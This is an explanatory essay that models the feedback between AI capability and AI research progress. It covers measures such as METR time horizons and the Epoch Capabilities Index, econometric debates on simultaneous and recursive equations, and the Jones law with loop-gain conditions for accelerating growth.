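# Feedback between AI capability and AI research progress: causal models, identification and forecasts

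## The quantities and the question

AI research is the work of making AI systems more capable. Researchers think of a change to how a system learns, try it at small scale, and keep what works for the next large training run. Until recently, people did almost all of this. Now AI systems write code for the experiments, launch some of them and monitor them. AI systems that carry out a task over many steps on their own are called agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

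There are two competing models of AI progress. In the first, researchers and compute (the processing power of computer chips) produce better algorithms, which produce more capable systems, but those systems don't speed up later research. In the second, the systems are also used in research, where they increase how much the same people and chips can do. The difference matters most when hiring and chip purchases level off. Progress then slows in the first model, but in the second it may continue at the same pace or even speed up.

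Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn both pictures into equations. They start from economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, in which researchers improve a technology and the existing technology makes the next improvement easier or harder to find. So even the first picture contains a small loop, from technology back to itself. They then add an arrow from AI capability to the rate at which algorithms improve. This arrow completes what they call the core feedback loop, and the dispute is about how strong that loop is.

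### The variables

Capability, written C, is how well AI systems perform tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could complete software tasks that take a programmer about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) compares these figures, which come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

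Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, A triples. Cunningham and colleagues use the example of training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for this by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold by this measure.

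The word "compute" covers three different uses, which causes much confusion. Training compute, T, goes into the run that produces a finished model. Experimental compute, E, goes into trying out ideas. Inference compute for research, K, runs finished models as research assistants. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs and 90% into experiments, which include any training that did not directly shape a released product. They found no public data on K's share of spending. OpenAI has since given a partial indication of K's size, reporting that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October 2026.

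Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. If algorithms become three times as efficient and a developer doubles the physical compute in its training run, effective training compute rises sixfold.

Research effort, R, is a single index of all the inputs to research: human researchers (L), E and K. Cunningham and colleagues compute its growth as the average growth of the inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose a laboratory spends half its research budget on people and half on experiments. If the number of people grows by 10% and experimental compute by 30%, research effort grows by about 20%. They state that the index assumes all inputs interact in the same way with the algorithms already known. In the second picture, capability raises R because a better model gets more research out of the same chips and staff.

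A is a stock, a quantity that accumulates and has a value at each moment. The improvements that researchers add over a period are a flow, written Ȧ and read "A-dot". If A is 100 in January and researchers add 20 over the year, the flow is 20 a year and the growth rate, Ȧ/A, is 20%. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the feedback acts on the flow, so a better AI model today changes how fast algorithms improve but not how good they are today.

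A variable is exogenous if a model takes its value from outside and endogenous if the model determines it. For example, L is exogenous if a company keeps its research staff at 1,000 whatever its systems can do, and endogenous if it uses the revenue from each new system to hire another 100 people. The same quantity can be exogenous in one model and endogenous in another. Cunningham and colleagues first hold training compute fixed, and later let AI revenue pay for more of it.

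### Elasticities and log points

The strength of each arrow in these models is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that a one per cent change in another causes while other inputs stay the same. In symbols, the elasticity of Y with respect to X is ∂log Y/∂log X. With an elasticity of 0.5, one per cent more researchers bring half a per cent more improvements, and if the elasticity stays at 0.5, four times as many researchers bring twice as many improvements. Elasticities along a path multiply, so if one per cent more A gives 0.8 per cent more C, and one per cent more C gives 0.5 per cent more R, then one per cent more A gives 0.4 per cent more R. Acceleration therefore depends on whether a product of elasticities exceeds one.

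Percentages are awkward for quantities that triple every year, because two triplings make 800% growth, not 400%. Growth in AI is easier to state in log points, which are changes in the natural logarithm and can be added across years. A tripling is 1.10 log points, and two triplings are 2.20. The 700-fold gain above is 6.55 log points over seven years, or 0.94 a year, which means A grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

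### Two measures of capability

A is defined in terms of computation, and a laboratory can count its researchers and chips. Capability is harder to quantify, and the literature mainly uses two measures.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's documentation lists 41 of them. A statistical model infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of systems that have taken several benchmarks, and systems that do well on the hard ones score higher. This lets Epoch AI compare systems from different years even when no single benchmark can separate them, because each is either too hard for the older systems or too easy for the newer ones. Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Scores are meaningful only relative to one another,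 so the index is used to compare systems and to show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

METR's time horizon uses human working time instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Contractors with relevant skills attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time t:

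log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is 2 to the power α/β. With α = 3, β = 0.5 and t in minutes, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the predicted chance of success on a task twice as long is 38%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a capable person who is new to the project, not how long an agent can work unattended.

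Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. More recent estimates put the doubling time near four months. The horizons of the most capable models are much less certain than the trend. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is estimated at 12 hours, but Lee reports that METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

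METR responded with a new set of tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the tasks are much longer and more open-ended, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Judgement lagged behind, and when METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

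That gap matters for research because much of the work is judging what to try. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. A 12-hour horizon is therefore poor evidence that a system can do a researcher's daily work.

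Neither measure has a natural unit. Minutes measure how long a task takes a human, but they measure AI ability only loosely. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

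The ECI's scale is not tied to any outside measure. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test and intends equal gaps to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though only "in theory". Gregory Lewis objects in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that the statistical model's assumptions determine the size of the gaps, as they do with IQ.

Even the shape of progress depends on the choice of measure. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. On that conversion, a steady rise of 15 points a year would be equivalent to a horizon that doubled every four months. The same progress would be linear on the index and exponential in the horizon, and both descriptions would fit the data.

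A claim that progress has sped up also depends on a scale. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence is that test scores rose faster. A doubling in the rate at which scores rise shows that progress has doubled in speed only if a one-point gain represents as much progress at the top of the scale as it does lower down.

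The unit of C does not affect the most important calculation, which is how much a doubling of A raises research effort. Suppose a doubling of A adds 4 ECI points, and each point raises research effort by 5%. Research effort then rises by about 22%. If Epoch redrew the scale with points half the size, the doubling would add 8 points worth 2.5% each, and the total would still be about 22%. Both numbers must be in the same unit, so a modeller who takes one from the ECI and the other from METR's horizon must convert between them.

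### Four claims that share a name

People who say that AI is improving itself may mean any of four things. Cunningham and colleagues define them separately:

| Claim | Definition |
|---|---|
| Feedback exists | What a system produces today becomes an input to that system tomorrow |
| AI research is fully automatable | AI can make improvements on its own at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost |
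| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to accelerate progress in capability while outside inputs, such as researchers and training compute, do not grow |
| Intelligence explosion | Capability goes to infinity in finite time |

Feedback is the weakest of these claims and hardly controversial, since most technologies help to make their successors. Full automation is a much stronger claim. Even when research could be automated, people may still do it because companies adopt new tools slowly or because regulators require human involvement. As of late 2026, OpenAI says humans are still central to its research.

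The idea that one claim leads straight to the next goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine with more than human intelligence could build machines superior to itself. He wrote that the outcome would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

Cunningham and colleagues answer that progress would not accelerate, even with AI doing all the research, if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. Suppose that every doubling of A doubles the research AI completes in a month, but that each further doubling of A takes four times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows down even though no humans are involved. Conversely, AI that only makes human researchers more productive could produce acceleration if each improvement raised their productivity enough.

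Capability can accelerate forever without becoming infinite in a finite time. If each doubling of capability takes half as long as the last (12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on), infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If the nth doubling takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), progress also keeps speeding up, but the total time grows without limit, so capability is finite on every date. Real acceleration could also stop early, because the elasticities behind it can fall as AI research runs into a bottleneck.

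People have used "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for each of the first three claims. In a note on the paper, two of its METR authors classify these uses. They list Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who apply the term to any feedback from capability to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Favaro and Clark reserve it for fully autonomous growth.

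The ambiguity of "RSI" affects how readers understand claims about it. OpenAI defines RSI as AI accelerating the development of future AI, which by its own evidence is already happening, but says it does not intend to pursue "full RSI", which must mean something stronger. 80,000 Hours describes a loop in which each model helps to build the next and reports METR's judgement that this already accounts for most of Anthropic's speed-up, yet places the company only "on the cusp". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that full RSI may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. The METR note drops the term for technical purposes and focuses instead on how strong the feedback is and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

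## One-way chains, delayed feedback and simultaneous systems

The two pictures of AI progress differ by a single arrow, from capability back to research. How that arrow enters the equations depends on its timing, and there are three possible structures. In the equations below, the subscript t marks the period, f and h are functions, and u and v are shocks from outside the model, such as a new research grant (u) or a lucky training run (v).

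In a one-way chain, a modeller can order the equations so that no variable affects an earlier one:

R_t = u_t
C_t = h(R_t) + v_t

On paper this is a line of arrows. Outside inputs lead to research effort, research effort leads to capability, and nothing leads back.

With delayed feedback, last period's capability affects this period's research:

R_t = f(C_{t−1}) + u_t
C_t = h(R_t) + v_t

The diagram now runs from capability in 2026 to research in 2027, and then to capability in 2027. No path returns to its starting point, because capability in 2026 and capability in 2027 are different variables. Within any one period, the equations still form a one-way chain.

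In a simultaneous system, research and capability determine one another within the same period:

R_t = f(C_t) + u_t
C_t = h(R_t) + v_t

This drawing is a circle of two arrows. Nobody can calculate either variable first, so the modeller has to solve both equations together.

The word "recursive" can mean opposite things in econometrics and AI research. Econometricians, who apply statistics to economic data, call a one-way chain a "recursive system" because its variables follow from one another in order. Modern work on causality keeps this usage. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) note in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* that models without cycles are also known as recursive models. In AI research, however, recursive self-improvement is a loop. An economist who calls AI progress recursive may therefore mean that it contains no feedback, which is not how an AI researcher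 would understand the word.

### A worked example

Let r and c be small percentage changes in research effort and capability, relative to what they would otherwise have been. Suppose that

r = 0.4c + u
c = 0.5r + v

Both coefficients are elasticities, so a 1% gain in capability raises research effort by 0.4%, and a 1% increase in research effort raises capability by 0.5%. If a funder pays for enough extra staff and chips to raise research effort by 1%, and keeps paying, u goes from 0 to 1 and stays there, while v stays at 0.

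If AI plays no part in research, the first equation becomes r = u. Research rises by 1 and capability by 0.5, and neither changes further.

With the loop, substituting the second equation into the first gives r = 0.4 × 0.5r + u, or 0.8r = u. A one-unit push therefore raises research by 1.25 and capability by half of that, 0.625. The rise in capability equals 0.5/(1 − 0.4 × 0.5), so the loop multiplies the effect of the push by 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25.

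Now let capability affect research one period late, so that r_t = 0.4c_{t−1} + u_t. In the first period research rises by 1 and capability by 0.5, as in the chain. In the second period the better systems add 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to research, which brings research to 1.2 and capability to 0.6. Capability then rises to 0.62 and 0.624. Each increase is a fifth of the previous one, so capability approaches 0.625.

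Capability therefore settles at the value given by the simultaneous equations if the funder keeps paying. If the funder pays for only one period, capability is 0.5 above its baseline, then 0.1, then 0.02, and the effect fades toward zero.

### The dispute over simultaneous equations

Economists met such circles long before AI researchers did. Families spend out of their income, for example, and what they spend becomes other people's income. Trygve Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist, took up the statistical side of the problem in *The Statistical Implications of a System of Simultaneous Equations*, the opening article of Econometrica (1943). As *Haavelmo's Contributions to Simultaneous-Equations Estimation* (2014) recounts, his papers of 1943 to 1947 introduced systems of structural equations and derived their reduced form. A structural equation describes one mechanism, such as how capability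 affects research. The reduced form gives each variable in terms of outside influences alone. In the worked example it is

r = 1.25u + 0.5v
c = 0.625u + 1.25v

The reduced form is enough to predict the effect of a shock, but not to determine how much of that effect came through the feedback loop.

In 1953, Herbert Simon proposed a way to derive causal order from structural equations. His procedure finds the smallest set of equations with as many unknowns as equations, solves it, substitutes the results into the remaining equations, and repeats. A variable solved earlier is a cause of any later variable whose equation contains it. In the chain, r = u has one unknown, so research comes first and capability second. In the loop, both equations contain both unknowns, so the procedure puts research and capability in one block and gives no order within it. Delayed feedback restores the order, because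 last period's capability is already known.

The Swedish statistician Herman Wold did not accept that a block without an order could explain anything causally, partly because of how it treats equilibrium. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he pointed out that a simultaneous system takes instantaneous equilibrium as a basic assumption, whereas in a causal chain a tendency towards equilibrium has to follow from the model. In the worked example, the delayed version reaches 0.625 step by step, while the simultaneous version is at that value from the start.

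As a compromise, Wold and the American economist Robert Strotz, in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems* (1960), gave the coefficients of a simultaneous system a causal meaning by supposing that a causal chain underlies it. The simultaneous system then either approximates that chain or describes its equilibrium. Both readings fit the example, because the delayed effect is very close to 0.625 after four periods and eventually settles at exactly 0.625.

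The econometrician R. L. Basmann took Wold and Strotz to claim that only triangular systems can be causal and recursive, which he thought was too narrow. A system is triangular if its equations can be ordered so that each variable depends only on earlier ones, so the table of coefficients has zeros on one side of its diagonal. In *The Causal Interpretation of Non-Triangular Systems of Economic Relations*, Basmann (1963) constructed a counter-example, a causal and recursive model that is not triangular and has correlated shocks. Wold and Strotz (1963) published a two-page reply in the same issue, *The Causal Interpretability of Structural Parameters*.

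The equations for a one-way chain can be rewritten to look like a loop. Suppose research is r = u and capability is c = 0.5r + v, where u and v are shocks. The first equation can be rewritten as r = −2c + 2(u + v). The new pair has the same solution, r = u, but each variable now appears in the other's equation, and the shocks are correlated because v appears in both equations. The two versions differ only when someone intervenes to set capability. Research then stays the same according to the chain, but falls by 2 for every unit increase in capability according to the rewritten equation. A modeller cannot tell from the algebra alone which version describes the mechanism.

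In *Causation and Specification in Economic Theory and Econometrics* (1969), the economist Franklin Fisher proposes a practical way to match equations to variables. The test is to imagine that a government sets every variable but one by decree. The equation that determines the remaining variable is that variable's own equation. The investment equation, for instance, describes what firms would invest at given prices, output and interest rates. So two variables can determine each other and still have separate mechanisms.

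Fisher agreed with Wold that economic processes are not simultaneous, but disagreed with him about the models. He thought the useful question was whether simultaneous equations are a good approximation to a process with very short delays, and he derived a condition for this. In a two-equation loop like the one above, the product of the two coefficients must be at least −1 and less than 1.

The condition fails if the 0.4 in the example is raised to 2.4, which makes the product 1.2. The simultaneous formula then gives 0.5/(1 − 1.2) = −2.5, so more money for research would apparently make AI systems worse. The delayed version gives 0.5, 1.1, 1.82, 2.68 and so on without limit, so it never reaches the formula's solution. In larger models Fisher's condition is stricter, because it must also hold for every subset of the equations. A modeller who linked research, capability, revenue and chips in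 one simultaneous system would have to check each combination.

### What yearly data hide

An AI model has to exist before it can help build its successor, so on a monthly scale the loop from capability to research is delayed feedback. Yearly figures make this order hard to see. OpenAI estimates that its agents became much better at research tasks during 2026. A single figure for that year's research effort would therefore combine work done with weaker and stronger tools, and the year's capability figure would include gains that those tools helped to make.

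How simultaneous the data look depends on how the delay compares with the year. The following figures come from the worked example, with the push starting on 1 January and capability responding to research at once:

| Delay before capability affects research | Average rise in capability over the first year (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.500 |
| 6 months | 0.550 |
| 3 months | 0.586 |
| 1 month | 0.612 |
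| No delay (simultaneous) | 0.625 |

If feedback takes a year to arrive, the system can't be distinguished from a one-way chain during the first year. When the delay is only a month, simultaneous equations are nearly correct over longer periods, but they are wrong for each individual month because they treat the feedback as immediate.

Yearly data need not form a one-way chain, even though causes come before effects. Fisher makes this point in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* about data averaged over periods much longer than the causal delay. He adds that econometricians' one-way chains usually also require the shocks to different equations to be uncorrelated, which rarely holds for a whole economy because some events affect many equations at once. In AI, one obvious candidate for such an event is a better generation of chips, which raises research and capability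 together by making experiments cheaper and allowing larger training runs.

Some decisions may really be simultaneous. Fisher thought that the sequence of stimulus and response breaks down when a few large rivals each choose based on what they expect the others to choose. Two AI companies that set their research budgets by guessing each other's plans would be in this position, but a model and its successor are not.

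Strotz (1960), in *Interdependence As a Specification Error*, argues that leaving a delay out of a model causes problems for estimation, however short the delay. Statisticians often estimate coefficients by maximizing the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed data for each possible set of coefficients. As the delay shrinks to zero, he contends, the likelihood function of the delayed model does not approach that of the simultaneous model, so the right estimation procedure differs in kind from the one that ignores the delay. He described the analysis as exploratory and not completely rigorous.

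Whether Strotz was right depends largely on how shocks to research behave over time. If each day brings a fresh shock, unrelated to earlier ones, yesterday's capability cannot reflect today's shock, so a simple regression of research on yesterday's capability is sound. With no delay, the regression has to use today's capability, which already reflects today's shock, so it is biased. This is the sudden break that Strotz had in mind. But if shocks change gradually, yesterday's capability already reflects most of today's shock, so a short delay hardly reduces the bias and there is no sudden break.

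Fisher reports that the economist W. M. Gorman made a similar point, that under "natural" assumptions about the continuity of the shocks, the usual estimators for simultaneous systems reappear in the limit. By 1969 Fisher considered this established for observations at separate points in time and had little doubt that it held for averages too. His earlier paper, *On the Cost of Approximate Specification in Simultaneous Equation Estimation* (1961), gave a more general reason not to worry about small errors in a model. It showed that a good approximation is good enough for consistency, in the sense that with enough data the estimates end up near the truth.

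Gradual shocks seem to describe AI research better. A new data centre, or a team hired from a rival, raises a company's research effort for many months and often through more than one model release. If shocks are gradual, the delay between models does not justify estimating yearly data as though they came from a one-way chain.

### Interventions in models with loops

Computer scientists and statisticians have since developed a general theory of causal models that may contain loops. In a structural causal model, each variable has its own equation. An intervention, such as Fisher's government decree, replaces some of the equations and leaves the others unchanged.

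The definition matters because policies that sound alike can be different interventions. In the worked example, a grant that adds 1% to research from outside raises capability by 0.625%, since better systems then raise research further. A law that holds research effort at exactly 1% above its baseline raises capability by only 0.5%, because it replaces the research equation with r = 1 and so removes the feedback. A rule that halves the use of AI in research keeps the feedback but reduces the effect of capability on research from 0.4 to 0.2. The same grant then raises capability by 0.5/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.556%. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) calls changes of this last type soft interventions, because the variable still responds to some of its old causes.

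What could it mean for two variables to be causes of each other in the same equations? Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, give an answer close to the equilibrium reading of Wold and Strotz. They start from differential equations, which state how fast each variable changes, and look for the state in which all change stops. For the worked example, suitable equations are

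ṙ = 0.4c + u − r
ċ = 0.5r + v − c

where the dot again means the rate of change. Research rises when it is below 0.4c + u and falls when it is above. Once both rates of change are zero, the original two equations are what remains.

Mooij and colleagues' main illustration is a row of masses joined by springs. If someone holds one mass in a new place, friction eventually brings the others to rest in new places too. Each resting position depends on its neighbours' positions, so the loop between them is real, even though all the motion runs forward in time. Mooij and colleagues use this example to answer those who equate causal order with time order, arguing that a variable in a causal model need not be a measurement at a particular moment.

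The method works only if the system settles into a single state from every starting point, and still does so after the intervention. The standard predator-prey model fails this test because its populations cycle forever. Even when the method works, the equilibrium equations contain no information about speed, since they are the same whether research adjusts to better AI within a week or within a decade. This is a severe limitation for questions about AI progress, because people usually want to know how fast it will happen.

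Loops also bring problems that chains never have. The equations of a chain always have exactly one solution. Bongers and colleagues show that a model with a loop may have none, or several, and that an intervention can turn a model with one solution into a model without a unique one. A small extension of the example shows how. Let p be regulatory restraint, which grows as research grows:

r = c − p + u
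c = r + v
p = 0.5r

These equations have one solution, r = 2(u + v). If a government abolishes the restraint, setting p to zero, the equations become r = c + u and c = r + v, which contradict each other unless u + v is zero. This is because, with the delay put back in, research now grows by u + v every period instead of settling.

The physicist Sergei Kalinin recently defended Wold's position in a preprint, *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026). He argues that in physical systems where influences take time to travel, a loop at a single instant appears only because the model leaves out time. When time is included, the loop becomes a sequence without cycles. He also argues that equilibrium erases the direction of cause and effect rather than just hiding it. In the gas law PV = nRT, for example, neither pressure nor volume causes the other until someone compresses or heats the gas. Kalinin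 still accepts models with loops for equilibria and for coarser levels of description, so his disagreement with Mooij and colleagues is mostly about which level is fundamental.

### Systems that keep growing

Simultaneous equations can describe the equilibrium a system settles into, such as a spring at rest. That interpretation doesn't fit the level of algorithmic efficiency, which keeps changing as long as research produces improvements. It could still fit growth rates.

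To test this, let N stand for the research inputs that come from outside the loop, and suppose they grow at a constant rate n. Hold training compute fixed and measure capability so that it rises one for one with A. As in the worked example, a 1% gain in capability raises research effort by 0.4%. Finally, suppose that improvements get harder to find, so that when A doubles, the same research effort produces a quarter of the percentage growth. Writing g for the growth rate of A, and choosing units to suit, this gives

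R = N × A^0.4
g = Ȧ/A = R/A²

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so g itself grows at the rate n + 0.4g − 2g = n − 1.6g. It stops changing when g = n/1.6 = 0.625n. Without the feedback, 0.4g drops out and g settles at 0.5n. These are the same two answers as in the worked example, but for growth rates instead of levels.

So an equilibrium reading is possible only for a system that has reached a balanced growth path, where growth rates are constant. Such a path may not exist. If the elasticity of research effort to capability were 2 or more instead of 0.4, g would keep rising as long as outside inputs grew.

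The same equations imply that the system can return slowly to a balanced path after a disturbance. Suppose that outside inputs grow by 0.8 log points a year (a factor of about 2.2) and that a funder permanently raises them by 1%. A eventually settles 0.625% above the path it would otherwise have followed, as the simultaneous equations predict, but it is only 0.34% above that path after one year and 0.50% after two. This calculation includes no delay between better AI and more research. A responds slowly because research adds to a stock of known improvements, and that stock takes time to adjust. The table of delays above assumes that capability responds to research at once, so it makes yearly data look more simultaneous than they probably are.

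Growth does not seem to have settled at a constant rate recently either, since the doubling time of METR's time horizon has shortened, though that comparison depends on the choice of scale. If growth rates are still changing, using equations that describe only their steady-state values will give the wrong estimate of the feedback's strength, and a model of this period needs to include both the delay and the slow accumulation of improvements.

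## When feedback produces acceleration

In the growth example above, progress settled at a constant rate because a 1% gain in capability raised research effort by only 0.4%. If the same gain had raised effort by 2% or more, progress would have kept speeding up. This threshold depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much research effort better AI supplies.

### The Jones law

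Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, set out to correct models in which a larger research workforce means permanently faster growth, because data from industrialised economies contradicted them. His equation, applied to algorithms, is

Ȧ = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant that depends on the units. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g_A = Ȧ/A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

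The exponent λ describes what extra effort adds at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the improvements. It is usually lower because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort gives the same percentage growth forever, and if β is 1, that growth halves whenever A doubles. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites two meta-analyses of earlier studies, which found fairly strong duplication and a weaker tendency for ideas to get harder to find.

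Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, offers two theoretical reasons why AI research should follow this law. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and each idea improves algorithms by a proportion rather than a fixed amount. The paper also draws an analogy with manufacturing, where costs often fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Eth and Davidson admit that most of this support is speculative or indirect, and that their conclusions could be badly wrong if the law is wrong.

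### Returns to research

As in the earlier growth example, the growth rates of the factors add up, so the Jones law implies that g_A itself grows at the rate

λ × g_R − β × g_A

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. On a balanced growth path g_A is constant, so this expression is zero and

g_A / g_R = λ/β = r

This ratio, r, is the returns to research. If research effort grows by 1 log point a year and r is 0.5, A grows by 0.5 log points a year. When A grows faster than that, the expression is negative and A's growth slows back toward 0.5.

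The ratio r is also the number of times A doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort eventually grows at that rate too, so both definitions give the same number.

If AI contributes nothing to research, long-run growth depends only on outside inputs. Jones reached this conclusion for whole economies, where long-run growth depends on things like population growth. A company that stopped adding researchers and chips would still find improvements, but its percentage growth would fall towards zero.

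### The loop through capability

We now assume that better algorithms produce more capable systems, which add to research effort. ε_CA is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, and ε_RC is the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability.

If A rises by 1%, the flow of improvements Ȧ changes in two ways. The term A^(1−β) raises it directly by (1 − β)%. Meanwhile capability rises by ε_CA%, research effort by ε_RC × ε_CA%, and Ȧ by λ times that. These small effects add up, so the total elasticity of Ȧ to A is

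(1 − β) + λ × ε_RC × ε_CA

Cunningham and colleagues compare this total with 1. The growth rate is Ȧ/A, so if a 1% rise in A increases Ȧ by more than 1%, the growth rate rises with A. With outside inputs fixed, any acceleration comes from the loops alone. If AI revenue pays for more compute, the condition for acceleration has extra terms.

Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires

(1 − β) + λ × ε_RC × ε_CA > 1

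Subtracting (1 − β) from both sides leaves λ × ε_RC × ε_CA > β. Dividing by β, which must be positive for this step, gives

r × ε_RC × ε_CA > 1

The left side is the loop gain. (Cunningham and colleagues use that name once for the last two factors alone.) A lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually raises A by r%, which raises capability, which increases research effort again. The loop gain is the size of this second increase in research effort, in percent. If it is more than 1%, each increase leads to a larger one.

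In the earlier growth example, λ was 1, β was 2, ε_RC was 0.4 and ε_CA was 1, so r = λ/β was 0.5 and the loop gain was 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. With r at 0.5, acceleration would require the product of ε_RC and ε_CA to exceed 2.

Cunningham and colleagues also express the threshold in terms of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set r at about 1 and estimate that one log point of A corresponds to about 6.5 index points. The loop gain then exceeds 1 if each index point adds more than about 15% to research effort.

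### Three growth paths

Suppose λ and β are both 0.4, so that r is 1. Doubling research effort then produces 32% more improvements at any moment, and doubling A cuts the growth from a given effort by 24%. The three paths below differ only in how much a 1% rise in A increases research effort. In each, A starts out growing at 1.1 log points a year, a rate that would triple it in a year, and outside inputs stay fixed.

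| Rise in research effort per 1% rise in A | Loop gain | Total elasticity | Growth rate after a tenfold rise in A | Years to 10-fold | Years to 100-fold | Years to 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 times the initial rate | 2.7 | 6.9 | 13.6 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | Unchanged | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 1.5% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.58 times the initial rate | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

The fourth column follows from the growth rate being proportional to A^(total elasticity − 1). For the last row, this gives 10^0.2 ≈ 1.58.

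In that row, the first doubling takes about seven months and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a total of 1/(0.2 × 1.1) ≈ 4.5 years, at which point the formula diverges.

The formula keeps the total elasticity at 1.2 however large A becomes, so the divergence date should not be read as a forecast. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, the formula implies that about 15 minutes before the divergence, an equally capable model could be trained with a single operation. The elasticities would have to fall long before then. The date is also very sensitive to the total elasticity. The divergence comes after 4.5 years at 1.2, 9 years at 1.1 and 18 years at 1.05.

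The loop gain determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does so also depends on β. The total elasticity exceeds 1 by β × (loop gain − 1). With a loop gain of 1.5, the total elasticity is 1.2 if β is 0.4, and the formula diverges after 4.5 years. If β is 1, the total elasticity is 1.5 and the formula diverges after 1.8 years. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, points out that the most reliable estimates usually concern the ratio λ/β rather than either exponent. Such estimates help to show which side of the threshold AI is on, but they leave the speed of any acceleration much less certain.

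### When AI does all the research

Debates about an intelligence explosion often use a simpler test, which is whether r is above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives it from two assumptions. AI does all the research, and the stock of chips, c, is constant. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R = cA. Putting this into the Jones law gives

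g_A = δ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if r is greater than 1. This is a special case of the loop-gain condition in which a 1% rise in A increases research effort by 1%, so the last two factors multiply to 1 and the loop gain equals r.

Forethought illustrates the same test with AI researchers who write papers. At first, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the model diverges after 8 months. These cases correspond to r of about 0.63 and 1.7.

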